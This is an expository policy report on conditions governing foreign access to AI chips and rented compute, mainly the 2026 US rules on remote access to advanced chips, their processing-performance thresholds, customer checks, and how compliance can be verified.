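# Conditions on foreign access to AI computing by destination and end use, and how compliance can be verified

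## Computing capacity, who controls it, and conditions on its use

Developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) need very large amounts of computing capacity, known in the field as *compute*. It comes from specialised chips that a small number of companies design and that the United States, more than any other country, controls through its export laws. The governments and companies that control these chips increasingly let others use them only on *access terms*, which are conditions the user must meet to get or keep access. An access term may restrict who can rent the capacity or what the user does with the chips, or require the chips to stay in a particular country. States have long attached comparable terms to foreign use of their military bases, ports and airspace. In both settings, whoever sets a term needs a way to check whether the user complies, and checking is often harder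 than writing the term.

### Chips, data centers and rented compute

An AI chip is a processor that performs many similar calculations at once. The best-known kinds are the graphics processing unit (GPU), the main product of the American company NVIDIA, and the tensor processing unit (TPU), designed by Google. No single chip can train a leading model, so companies link thousands of chips in data centers, buildings that supply power, cooling and network connections.

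A data center of this kind costs so much to build that many AI developers rent computing capacity instead. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) uses the term *compute provider* for a firm that makes computing resources available for AI work. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud are among the largest. The customer sends programs and data over a network, and the provider runs them on its chips and returns the results. This is called *remote access*. The customer never possesses the chips and may be on a different continent from them.

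Training a model is one of two jobs for which developers use compute. The developer feeds the model enormous quantities of text, images or other data, and an automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, its *weights*, to reduce its mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the first and heaviest stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of GPUs or TPUs. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to the US government, Heim and Egan (2023) calculated the chips and money needed for a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the reporting threshold in a 2023 US executive order that has since been revoked. At 40% utilization, the run would occupy at least 48,000 NVIDIA H100 chips for 60 days, and at $5 per chip-hour it would cost at least $350 million.

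The other job is inference, which means running the finished model to answer questions. A single answer takes little compute, but a popular service produces millions of them. Newer "reasoning" models use more compute per answer because they work through intermediate steps first.

Training and inference also need different hardware setups. Chips that train a large model together constantly exchange partial results, so they need fast links, while a company can split inference among small groups of chips in several buildings. A limit on large connected clusters therefore restricts training more than inference. That limit is probably a weaker safeguard than it was when Heim and Egan wrote, because a growing share of recent progress comes from later training stages and from extra compute at the time of use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The report also describes methods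 that spread training over several data centers.

### One chip from designer to customer

NVIDIA designs chips but does not make them. The *Business* chapter of its February 2026 annual report names TSMC and Samsung as the makers of its silicon wafers, and Hon Hai and Wistron among the contractors that assemble and test its products. Control is strongest at this stage because NVIDIA can decline an order, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that administers export controls on AI chips, can refuse the license that many foreign sales require.

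The chip next goes into a server built by a firm such as Dell, Lenovo or Super Micro. Some customers buy from the server maker or from NVIDIA directly. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) shows that others buy through a longer chain, in which a few big distributors sell to resellers, many of them small firms scattered around the world, and the resellers sell to the final customer. Each seller can turn away the next buyer but knows little about the buyers after that. Even NVIDIA has to estimate where its end customers are. In its *Segment Information* for fiscal year 2026, it estimates that 76% of its data-center revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan traces back to end customers in the United States and Europe.

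The law makes up for this only in part. Under US rules, NVIDIA and the server makers are liable for what happens after a resale only if they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert the chips. BIS guidance requires sellers to ask questions when a deal shows warning signs and bars them from deliberately avoiding the answers. Foreign resellers are liable too, because US export law still applies to the chips abroad. Avellar and Grunewald point out that enforcing the law there would require access to foreign companies' records and perhaps inspections, which are hard to arrange without the cooperation of the governments involved.

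If the chip ends up in a data center in Malaysia, the firms that sold it cannot turn it off. They can withhold repairs, technical support or the next shipment. BIS can impose civil penalties on the owner, and the Justice Department can seek an arrest. These threats may well deter an owner, but they don't disable the chip.

A data center's operator can stop a prohibited use of its computers. If the operator rents out capacity, it decides which customers to accept, measures their use in order to bill them, and can end their access at any time. But a customer may rent in bulk and sublet, or train a model on behalf of a third company, and the operator's records will then show only that customer.

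In this example, Malaysia is the *host state*, the country where the data center is located. A host state can inspect the data center, order it to close, or keep chips out of the country. China can keep out American chips even when the US government allows their sale. NVIDIA reported in February 2026 that it had a US license to ship small amounts of its H200 chip to particular Chinese customers, but did not yet know whether China would let the chips in.

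### What renting changes

Whether compute is sold or rented makes a large difference to anyone who wants to control its use. Heim and Egan compared the two in 2023 and advised BIS to regulate rented compute through checks on large customers instead of a general ban.

| What the controller wants to govern | Chips sold abroad | Compute rented remotely |
|---|---|---|
| Country | The seller chooses the first destination, but not where the buyer later sends the chips | The provider can refuse customers by country, if it knows where they are from |
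| User | The seller can check the buyer once, at the sale | The provider can check identity repeatedly and close an account |
| Purpose | The seller cannot observe it | The provider sees the volume of use, a clue to the scale of the project |
| Later changes | The seller cannot alter or halt use | The provider can cap or cut off use at any time |

The column on sold chips is slightly out of date. NVIDIA is now developing software that estimates a chip's location from communication delays, though knowing the location does not let the company stop the chip.

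The column on rented compute lists what a provider could do, and each entry depends on the provider knowing its customer. A restricted company can rent through a shell company, or split its work among several providers so that none of them notices its size. Heim and Egan expected both tactics, and proposed that providers ask for the names of a customer's real owners and share limited information with one another. This burden is new because a provider has to know who its customer is for as long as the rental lasts, while a company that sells a server needs to know its buyer only on the day of the sale.

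The purpose of a customer's computing is the hardest thing for a provider to verify. Heim and colleagues judge that providers can probably tell large-scale training from inference and measure how much compute each uses, mostly with data they already collect. But providers cannot learn what data went into a model, or which tests its developer ran, without inspecting the customer's code and data. Customers pay for privacy, and some providers sell "confidential computing" designed to make such inspection technically impossible.

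Renting computing capacity also makes it less clear how export law applies, because only instructions and results cross the border. BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity fell outside its export rules, since the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the American rule of November 2026 on remote access as a significant exception to that advice. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) cites legal commentators who saw a US action of 2026 as the first enforcement of export controls against access to a running AI model, which is one step further from the hardware than renting computing capacity.

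### Who sets the terms

Terms of access to compute come from the supplier's government, the compute provider or the host state. Who sets a term largely determines whom it binds and who can notice a breach.

The US government sets many of its conditions on foreign access to AI chips through export licenses. NVIDIA warns investors that these licenses may carry "burdensome conditions regarding the installation, maintenance, and use" of its products. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips bound for China and Macau. One of its conditions is that the final recipient must run rigorous know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which establish who a customer is, who owns it and what it intends to do, to keep unauthorized parties from using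 the chips remotely. Such conditions bind the exporter and, through it, the recipient.

BIS is poorly positioned to detect a breach. It holds license applications and export filings, but Avellar and Grunewald note that these record cumulative shipments, not the hardware currently in a data center. The agency would learn that a recipient had given a prohibited customer access mainly through an inspection, an informant or intelligence.

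A compute provider sets its terms in the contract with its customer, and they bind only that customer. The provider is best able to see a breach because it runs the machines, but it loses revenue when it cuts a customer off. Outsiders have little way of telling whether a provider enforces its contracts, and where the provider and the AI developer are the same company, there may be no contract at all.

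Host states have so far done less, at least in public. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister announced that data centers there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. The requirement does not limit who may use the chips or for what. It would apply to every operator in Malaysia, whoever made the chips, and the government could check the reports against customs records and electricity meters. Neither would show whether a customer was logging in from abroad.

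Under the January condition, Washington requires a buyer to set terms for its own renters. If a renter breaks those terms, the buyer will probably be the first to know, but reporting the breach means exposing a paying customer and perhaps the buyer's own poor screening.

In the older practice of admitting foreign forces, by contrast, the host sets most of the terms. A state that lets a foreign military use a base or port may limit which operations the visitor can launch from it, or require *prior consultation*, meaning that the visitor must ask or inform the host before a specified use. States normally grant foreign military aircraft *diplomatic clearance* flight by flight to cross their airspace or land to refuel, and may ask about the route, cargo and purpose. The host can watch the ship dock and the aircraft land, but it is much harder to observe what the visitor does after leaving, and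 the host often depends on the visitor's account. Similarly, a compute provider can meter a customer's use without knowing its purpose.

### Declared use and verification

A *declared use* is the purpose a customer states before or during access. It may differ from the *end use*, which is the purpose the chips or compute ultimately serve.

Suppose a company orders 200 AI servers from a reseller and signs an end-use statement promising to run them in its own data center, use them to analyze medical scans, and neither resell them nor put them to military use. The reseller files the statement and ships the order. The reseller can't tell from the statement whether the company will keep its promise, because a company planning to send the servers on to a forbidden buyer the following week could sign the same one.

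The statement still has some value. It fixes what would count as a breach, exposes the signer to penalties for lying, and gives an investigator something to compare with the facts. The investigator might look up the company in a business register and find a hospital-software firm with years of accounts, or a firm that opened two months ago. They might also visit the data center and count the servers. *Verification* here means gathering evidence, beyond the user's own word, on whether the user has kept an access term. Avellar and Grunewald use a stricter definition, which requires information that settles the matter "with a high degree of confidence". But their list of methods includes some that they rate as low in effectiveness, such as comparing declared use with a customer's line of business. The looser meaning fits the available tools better, because most of them make a violation seem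 more or less likely without settling it.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) observes that export controls depend on someone being able to confirm the end use and the end user after a sale, detect chips diverted through third countries, and keep restricted parties from renting equivalent compute. The controls themselves do not provide these abilities.

Evidence can also be false. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men with ties to Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle servers to China. According to the indictment, the scheme used non-working replicas with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers to stand in for the missing machines during inspections. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to test whether the equipment runs.

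## The American license rules for foreign data centers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put its main conditions on foreign data centers into one rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) (RIN 0694-AK50, Federal Register document 2026-23529), which took effect on November 19, 2026. It amends the Export Administration Regulations, the American rules on which goods need an export license. It is an interim final rule, so it binds companies while the agency collects comments. Following Executive Order 14434, the rule uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", so an "advanced SI semiconductor" is an advanced AI chip.

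BIS wrote the rule because Chinese companies, which it had barred from buying the most advanced chips, could apparently still rent time on them in third countries. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips in these years, and links the rise to data centers that sold computing into China. Smugglers probably also took some of the chips to China. Chinese companies could also design their own chips and have a foreign factory make them. In November BIS tightened its controls on all three routes, though the factory provisions concern who designed a chip and have little bearing on access to data centers.

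### Chips, data centers and customers under section 744.24

The new section 744.24 requires a license for some chip shipments, depending on whom the data center serves. A supplier needs a license if it has "knowledge" that a covered item is going to a data center that provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 units of computing performance to or for companies from certain countries. The rule applies whether the supplier exports the item from the United States, sends it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country. BIS reviews applications case by case, and none of its standing license exceptions apply.

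The control covers advanced AI chips, the servers and computers that contain them, and related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory, a component that chipmakers buy separately. For many other goods, BIS disregards American parts that make up only a small share of a foreign-made product. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), this allowance does not apply here, so a covered chip stays under the control after a foreign manufacturer builds it into its own server.

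The license requirement can apply to a data center in any foreign country, even one run by an American company. The National Law Review reads the section as excluding data centers inside the United States, because chips that stay there have not been exported. A Chinese company would trigger the requirement by renting a thousand chips in Frankfurt, but not by renting them in Virginia.

The rules concern customers that are *restricted-country companies*, meaning companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed destinations. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) puts the number of countries at 22, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. A Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company qualifies, but the Beijing office of a Canadian company does not, at least under the wording BIS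 uses to introduce the control. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the group more broadly, including entities located in the listed countries.

The words "to or for" extend the control beyond the data center's direct customer. Suppose a Singaporean-owned firm rents 1,000 chips to train a model on commission for a company in Shenzhen. The firm is not a restricted-country company, but it is using the compute for one. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets the rule as covering customers that train or provide models for restricted-country companies. "Providing" a model is vague, and it is unclear whether an ordinary subscription to a finished model would count.

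BIS made one exception to the requirement based on purpose, for data centers that provide the computing only for a "commercial recommender system", such as software that suggests products in an online shop or ranks posts on social media. The definition quoted by WilmerHale covers tools "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for ranking, filtering or suggesting. A system that generates new content does not qualify. The exporter must also report the arrangement to BIS.

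Apart from that exception, the control depends on who the customer is and how much computing it gets, which a compute provider can at least partly observe. BIS's stated concern is that advanced models will support weapons development, military intelligence and cyber-espionage. Because the control uses a computing threshold as a proxy for these uses, it will also cover a Chinese company that rents 1,000 chips for drug research. Such a company can apply for a license, and the case-by-case review allows BIS to grant it.

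### The threshold in chips

BIS measures a chip's speed by its *total processing performance* (TPP), which is twice the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second, times the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An NVIDIA H100 performs about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, counting each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so its TPP is about 15,832 (989.5 × 16). "Aggregate TPP" is the sum of the TPPs of all the chips in a group.

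Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives 757.96. A data center can therefore provide restricted-country companies with 757 H100s without crossing the threshold, and the 758th chip crosses it. The National Law Review did the same sum for other hardware:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to cross the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X chip | 20,919 | 574 |
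| NVIDIA B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| NVIDIA B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| NVIDIA GB200 rack (72 chips) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| NVIDIA GB300 rack (72 chips) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

These numbers are small by the standards of frontier AI. At the utilization that Heim and Egan assumed, 758 H100s would take more than ten years to finish their example of a 10<sup>26</sup>-operation training run. The threshold will apply to many rentals that are far too small to train a leading model. BIS may have set it so low because it also wants to limit the running of advanced models, which takes fewer connected chips.

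TPP measures speed, so the length of a rental does not affect whether a customer exceeds the threshold. A customer that rents 800 H100s for a week is over the threshold, and one that rents 700 for three years is under it, although the second gets about 137 times as much computing.

A provider cannot stay under the threshold simply by spreading a customer's computing over several buildings. BIS adds up the access that restricted-country companies receive across "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A digital connection is enough to link them. If a provider rents a Chinese company 400 H100s in Johor and 400 in Jakarta, and runs the two sites as one system, BIS counts 800 toward the threshold.

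Morrison Foerster's lawyers suggest that operators with several sites consider whether to separate the computing that serves restricted-country customers. Separation would lower the count, but it would limit a customer's ability to train one large model across sites, because sites used that way are hard to describe as unlinked. A customer that only wants to run finished models can use separate sites with little loss. The linking test is therefore likely to restrict large training runs more effectively than inference.

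Section 744.24 also works alongside an older control. Since November 2023, section 744.23 has required a license for advanced chips that are "for" a restricted-country company, wherever that company is. BIS now interprets this to include chips in a data center where such a company is the "exclusive or primary" remote user, with more than half of the total compute. The two tests catch different rentals, as these hypothetical cases with one Chinese customer show:

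| H100s in the data center | H100s the customer rents | Over 12,000,000 TPP? | Over half of the compute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 300 | No (4.7 million) | Yes |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | Yes (15.8 million) | No |
| 1,000 | 800 | Yes (12.7 million) | Yes |
| 10,000 | 700 | No (11.1 million) | No |

The customer in the last row can keep renting without a license under either section, as long as no other restricted-country customer brings the data center's total over the threshold.

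### What a supplier must find out

A supplier breaks section 744.24 only if it ships with "knowledge" of the restricted use, which in US export rules includes awareness that the use is highly probable. A seller of servers rarely knows who rents them later, so a knowledge test alone would have excused most sellers. BIS addressed this in a note to the section that sets out what a supplier must do to show that it did not know.

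The supplier must obtain information about the data center's own know-your-customer checks and be able to give it to BIS. The checks must cover whether persons in Macau or a Group D:5 country directly or indirectly own or control any customer. This test is broader than the one for whether a license is required. For example, the checks would identify a Dutch company in which a Chinese fund holds 20%, but renting to that company would not by itself require a license, because its headquarters and ultimate parent are in the Netherlands. BIS says it wants to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spinoffs.

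If the data center refuses to supply the information, or cannot, BIS presumes that the supplier has knowledge. The supplier can rebut this only by resolving the doubt before it ships. In practice a sale can go one of three ways:

- The data center supplies its checks, and they show restricted-country use below the threshold or none at all. The supplier can ship without a license under section 744.24.
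- The checks show use above the threshold. The supplier must apply for a license.
- The data center does not supply enough information. The supplier must find the answer some other way, get a license or drop the sale.

A supplier that ships without a license must also notify the buyer. According to Jones Day, the supplier must explain in the notice that using the chips to serve restricted-country companies above the threshold will require a license, and that whoever uses or transfers the chips for this purpose must obtain it. The buyer cannot easily claim later that it was unaware of the requirement. BIS can also write to individual companies to tell them they need a license for particular shipments.

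The presumption gives data centers a strong reason to answer, since those that don't may not get their next servers. It does much less to prevent lying, because the supplier relies on records prepared by the data center, which earns money from the customers in question. If the records are false but plausible, the supplier can ship in good faith. As with an end-use statement, though, BIS gains a written claim that it can later check.

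Some data center operators will not know who uses their computing capacity, because their customers sublet it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not give suppliers and operators the information they now need. Operators whose contracts fall short will have to renegotiate them, and their customers may object on confidentiality grounds.

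### Later changes of use and existing customers

BIS treats a switch from a permitted to a prohibited end use as a "transfer (in-country)", which requires a license even if the chips stay in place and keep the same owner. For example, if an operator in Thailand buys 2,000 H100s to serve Thai banks and a year later wants to rent 900 of them to a developer in Shanghai, it needs a license first. This holds even if the operator had no part in the original import.

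BIS requires data centers that already served restricted-country companies above the threshold to obtain a license within 90 days of the effective date, by February 17, 2027, if they want to continue serving them. Because they must "obtain" the license by then, an application still pending on that day would not seem to be enough. Operators that miss the deadline "face future export restrictions".

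This part of the rule is hard to apply. WilmerHale notes that BIS did not identify the prohibition that the license would lift. BIS also did not define the "significant" volume of computing that brings a data center under the clause, although it seems to mean the 12,000,000 threshold. The penalty is clearer. BIS can stop the owner from buying more chips, and most operators will want newer ones within a few years.

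BIS also let shipments already in transit on the publication date proceed under the old rules if they arrived within 30 days.

### Five countries and the United Arab Emirates

The second control depends on the destination country. Shipments of advanced AI chips and servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, and transfers within those countries, now need a license whatever the end use. BIS considers the risk of diversion to prohibited users there unacceptable. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

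A supplier does not need this license if the recipient or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in the United States. The supplier must instead send BIS monthly reports with detailed product information. These reports will show what was delivered, but not where the chips are a year later.

The data-center control still applies under the exception. For example, a supplier needs no license based on the destination country to deliver 5,000 chips to an American cloud company in Malaysia. But if the company then rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer, section 744.24 applies to the company as it would to a Malaysian operator.

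BIS also put pressure on the five governments and any others in a similar position. It will monitor for countries that "tolerate evasion", which could face measures such as import restrictions, new license requirements and a lower status in the US export control system. Host states that ignored their data centers' customers before November now have a reason to check them.

Accounts of the rule differ on the United Arab Emirates. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists a new license requirement for the UAE, with an exception for transactions that involve only preapproved entities. BIS's summary names only the five countries. Morrison Foerster reports that the rule also restores earlier license requirements for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. The UAE was in Group D:4 when BIS set those requirements in 2023, so its requirement may be an old one that returned when BIS removed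 the rules that had replaced it.

The exception for preapproved entities may come from a separate decision. BIS's website, titled *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*, carries a July 10, 2026 headline announcing that the Commerce Department had eased export controls for the UAE. This connection is an inference, and a company shipping there would need to check section 742.6 as amended.

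### Sales of H200-class chips to China

The January 2026 rule on direct sales to China, which came ten months before the remote access rule, made chips eligible for case-by-case review if their TPP is below 21,000 and their memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip exchanges data with its memory, is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The Federal Register notice gives NVIDIA's H200, with a TPP of 15,832, and AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of 20,919, as examples. The B200 is over the limit, with a TPP of 36,000.

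To get a license, an exporter must meet several conditions. To protect American buyers, its total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it ships to customers for use in the United States, and production for China may not take factory capacity away from American orders. The sale must also comply with existing controls on end uses and end users. The recipient's customer checks must keep out unauthorized remote users, including companies that BIS already restricts under part 744 of the regulations, which now contains the data-center control.

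Both rules rely on customer checks. The January condition is meant to stop barred users, such as military ones, from logging in to a data center in China, while the November rule is meant to stop Chinese companies in general from renting large amounts of compute elsewhere. BIS will probably find the January condition harder to check, because an inspector would need the Chinese government's consent to visit a data center in China.

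Together, these rules produce some odd results. A company in Shenzhen can get case-by-case review for H200s to install in China. But BIS kept a presumption of denial for companies headquartered in China but located elsewhere (Federal Register, 2026), so the same company's Malaysian subsidiary would face a stricter standard for the same chips. If the subsidiary instead rents 758 H200s from a Malaysian data center, the review is again case by case.

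### The AI Diffusion Rule and validated end users

The November rule formally removed a broader scheme, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It appeared on January 15, 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It would have required a license to export advanced chips to any country, with exceptions for trusted destinations and small orders, and it added a control on the weights of some advanced models. A customer could have received 26,900,000 TPP a year without a license, or about 1,700 H100s. That is more than twice the new threshold, but the old limit applied to what a customer could buy, while the new one applies to what a data center can provide to restricted-country companies.

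BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule. On May 13, 2025, two days before the rule was to take effect, the agency announced that it would rescind it, and Reed Smith (2025) reports that Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told BIS staff not to enforce it. The text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, and companies could not be sure which parts still applied. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept some parts in November 2026, including the worldwide reach of its controls over foreign-made chips that depend on American technology.

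The Diffusion Rule built on the validated end-user program, under which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approves a foreign company in advance so that suppliers can ship to it without a separate license each time. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) opened the program to data centers. An applicant had to show that it could meet physical, cyber and personnel security standards and had no ties to foreign military or intelligence bodies. Under the Diffusion Rule, a company with "universal" status could build data centers almost anywhere on a single authorization if it kept to limits on how much of its AI computing it placed in each region, according to BIS's notice *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES*.

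Holland & Knight reports that the November rule removed the authorization for data centers. Under that authorization, operators had to pass a review before receiving chips, and they could later lose their approval. The restrictions in Section 744.24 depend on the operator's customers and apply for as long as the operator has the chips.

### Whether BIS can regulate remote access

BIS regulates AI chips under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers exports, reexports and transfers of items. Whether the act also covers renting out a chip's computing power is in dispute, partly because BIS had advised that such services fall outside its rules.

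BIS has a good answer for new shipments. Section 744.24 requires a license to send a physical chip to a data center, and the chip crosses a border. BIS has long made licenses depend on what the buyer will do with an item, for example in its controls on goods for missile or chemical weapons programs, and it calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". The old advice concerned what passes between a provider and its customer, so BIS can leave it in place and still regulate shipments from suppliers to providers.

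BIS's position is weaker on chips that are already abroad. The regulations define a transfer within a country as a change in an item's end use or end user, and BIS relies on this definition when it treats taking on a new customer as a transfer. An operator could reply that it is still the end user and still uses the chips to rent out computing. The 90-day clause is even easier to challenge, because it requires a license to continue a service that involves no new shipment or customer.

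WilmerHale points out that BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend the 2018 act to remote access through cloud services. Critics can fairly ask why BIS wanted the bill if it already had this power. But an agency may also support a bill to settle a doubt or to make its rules safer in court, so BIS's support does not prove that it lacked the power. The bill had some backing in both parties but was not law when WilmerHale wrote on November 18, 2026. If Congress does not pass it before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

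BIS also claims that part of the control is not new, because section 744.23 has since 2023 covered data centers whose main remote user is a restricted-country company. It says companies that violated the section should report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past arrangements "contestable". The 2023 text used the phrase "for an entity" and did not expressly mention rented compute.

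Later statements from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) give mixed signals about renting out compute. In May 2025 it issued a policy on chips used to train AI models, which Miller & Chevalier read as quietly extending its general end-use controls to companies that rent out compute. On May 31, 2026, its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* confirmed that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries need a license for advanced chips. The guidance did not mention renting, and it told bona fide data center operators that they did not have to stop ongoing use "until further notice". An operator with a large Chinese tenant could reasonably have concluded that it could keep serving that tenant.

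A company would find it difficult to challenge the rule in court, because the 2018 act exempts BIS's work under it from the usual judicial review of agency decisions. The company would probably have to argue that BIS went beyond the statute altogether or violated the Constitution. It could also wait and raise the point in its defense if BIS penalized it, but few operators will want to risk their supply of chips that way. The half of the control that covers new shipments looks much more likely to survive a challenge than the other half.

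The rule may also change before any court considers it. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster advises the industry to comment on the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites. BIS has posted instructions for the reports that companies must file to use the rule's exclusions, but warns that the instructions may change.

The leaders of the Bureau of Industry and Security may have less control over the outcome than usual. The agency's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule.

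## What counts as a destination or an end use

The November rule restricts some compute according to who uses it and some according to where the chips are. The same rental can be restricted under one test and allowed under the other. This matters less for ordinary goods, because a buyer usually receives and uses a machine in one country. With rented compute, a company in Singapore can use chips in Malaysia and send the results to Beijing. An access term based on "destination" therefore has to specify which of those countries counts.

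### Three meanings of destination

The simplest meaning of "destination" is the country where the chips are located. BIS uses this meaning in section 742.6 of its regulations, which requires a license for shipments to Malaysia and the four other countries BIS considers risky. Location also affects how BIS treats a license application. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), BIS presumes it will approve chips for the United Arab Emirates and for Country Groups D:1 and D:4, two other US lists of countries of concern. It presumes it will refuse most transactions involving Macau or Group D:5.

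To prove a chip's location, an investigator has to show that the chip, identified by serial number, was in a particular building on a particular date. Shipping papers record only the first delivery, so investigators learn of later moves through an inspection or a location signal from the chip.

Destination can also mean the country where the customer or its ultimate parent is based. BIS uses this meaning in sections 744.23 and 744.24, and it counts Hong Kong as part of China. Checkers establish where a company is based from documents such as company registers, shareholder lists and accounts, which do not always agree. A company might be registered in the Cayman Islands, with directors in Singapore and most of its engineers in Hangzhou. To find the ultimate parent, a checker has to trace ownership up through each shareholder, and one register that does not disclose shareholders can stop the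 search.

The third meaning is the country where the results take effect. That may be where the customer receives a finished model, where people read its answers, or where someone acts on them. For example, an Oslo company could rent chips in Sweden to run a chatbot whose users all live in Brazil. To prove this kind of destination, an investigator would need contracts, network records and often evidence of what people did after the computing ended, and the provider holds only some of these.

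American export law has mostly left out the third meaning. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces the policy to an advisory opinion of January 2009, in which BIS concluded that providing computing capacity fell outside its regulations. BIS reaffirmed this in 2014. It also considered that foreigners could remotely use software on an American server without causing an export, as long as they could not download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology. On this view nothing had left the country, so there was no destination to regulate. The November rule narrows that position by making coverage depend on who receives the capacity, but it still has no general test of where the results go.

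### Three levels of end use

Terms about purpose also vary, mainly in how much detail they require. The broadest terms name a sector, such as military or commercial. The January 2026 rule on chip sales to China is partly this broad, since the Federal Register notice requires a sale to satisfy BIS's controls on nonmilitary end uses and end users.

A term can instead name an activity, such as training or inference. BIS's exception for commercial recommender systems does this. An online shop could use the exception for a tool that ranks shoes, but not for one that writes shoe descriptions.

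The narrowest kind of term names a harm, such as the development of weapons of mass destruction (WMD) or support for military intelligence.

The same use can be allowed or prohibited depending on whether a rule is based on the user, the type of computation, or the purpose. An army hospital that uses a model to read X-rays is a military user running inference for a harmless purpose. A private chemical company that uses a model to design a nerve agent is a commercial user, also running inference, but its purpose is to develop a weapon of mass destruction. A ban on military use would block the hospital but not the chemical company.

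The levels also differ in what someone could prove. The sector depends largely on who the customer is, which a provider can research before the rental begins. The activity depends on the workload, and the provider's own machines may hold evidence of it. A harm depends on what the customer intends or later does, so the evidence may not exist yet when BIS has to decide on a license.

### The policy statement of May 2025

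BIS (2025) combined an activity, a customer's base and a harm in its policy statement on chips used to train AI models. It published the statement on May 13, 2025, the day it announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule. The statement describes three situations in which a company or person may need a license:

- A company sends advanced chips to anyone, including a compute provider, with "knowledge" that the recipient will use them to train AI models for or on behalf of a party based in Macau or a Group D:5 country.
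- A company that already has the chips abroad transfers them to that use.
- An American supports such training through a contract, a service or a job.

In all three cases, BIS also requires knowledge that the model will serve a WMD or military-intelligence end use or end user. A Malaysian provider that trains a translation model for a publisher in Shanghai meets the activity and customer conditions but not this one, whereas training a model for a Chinese nuclear weapons laboratory would meet all of them.

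Lawyers interpret the statement differently. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* treats training for a Chinese customer as a warning sign of a possible prohibited end use, which the provider must investigate. Mondaq's *US Commerce Department Announces New Export Compliance Expectations Related To Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes possible enforcement against providers that know, or have reason to know, that the chips will train models for such customers, and does not mention the condition about harm. The publisher's model would be a problem under the second reading, but the first fits the text better because that condition applies to the whole list.

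A cautious provider might still turn the publisher away. BIS also warned that it could put foreign companies that act against American security and foreign policy interests on its Entity List, even if they had broken no rule. Parties on the list need a license to receive American goods. One example BIS gives is training models that "could support" WMD or military-intelligence uses for customers from the listed countries, and many general-purpose models arguably could support such uses.

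The statement probably still stands, because A&O Shearman and Jones Day do not report its withdrawal in their accounts of the November rule, and it interprets general end-use controls that predate the AI Diffusion Rule. Section 744.24 has made it less important for large rentals, since that section's license requirement does not depend on proof of harm. The statement still matters for training below the section's threshold, though it does not cover inference. It may also matter inside the United States, where section 744.24 does not seem to apply, because BIS did not limit the part about American support to chips abroad.

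### What a company has to know

Most export controls impose strict liability, according to a Greenberg Traurig advisory carried by Mondaq (2026), so a company can violate them without knowing it. Civil penalties can reach about $370,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The license requirement for shipments to Malaysia appears to impose strict liability, because it applies whatever the buyer plans to do. Strict liability is harder to apply to end-use controls, since a seller cannot see how a product will be used when shipping it. BIS generally makes these controls depend on "knowledge", which does not require certainty.

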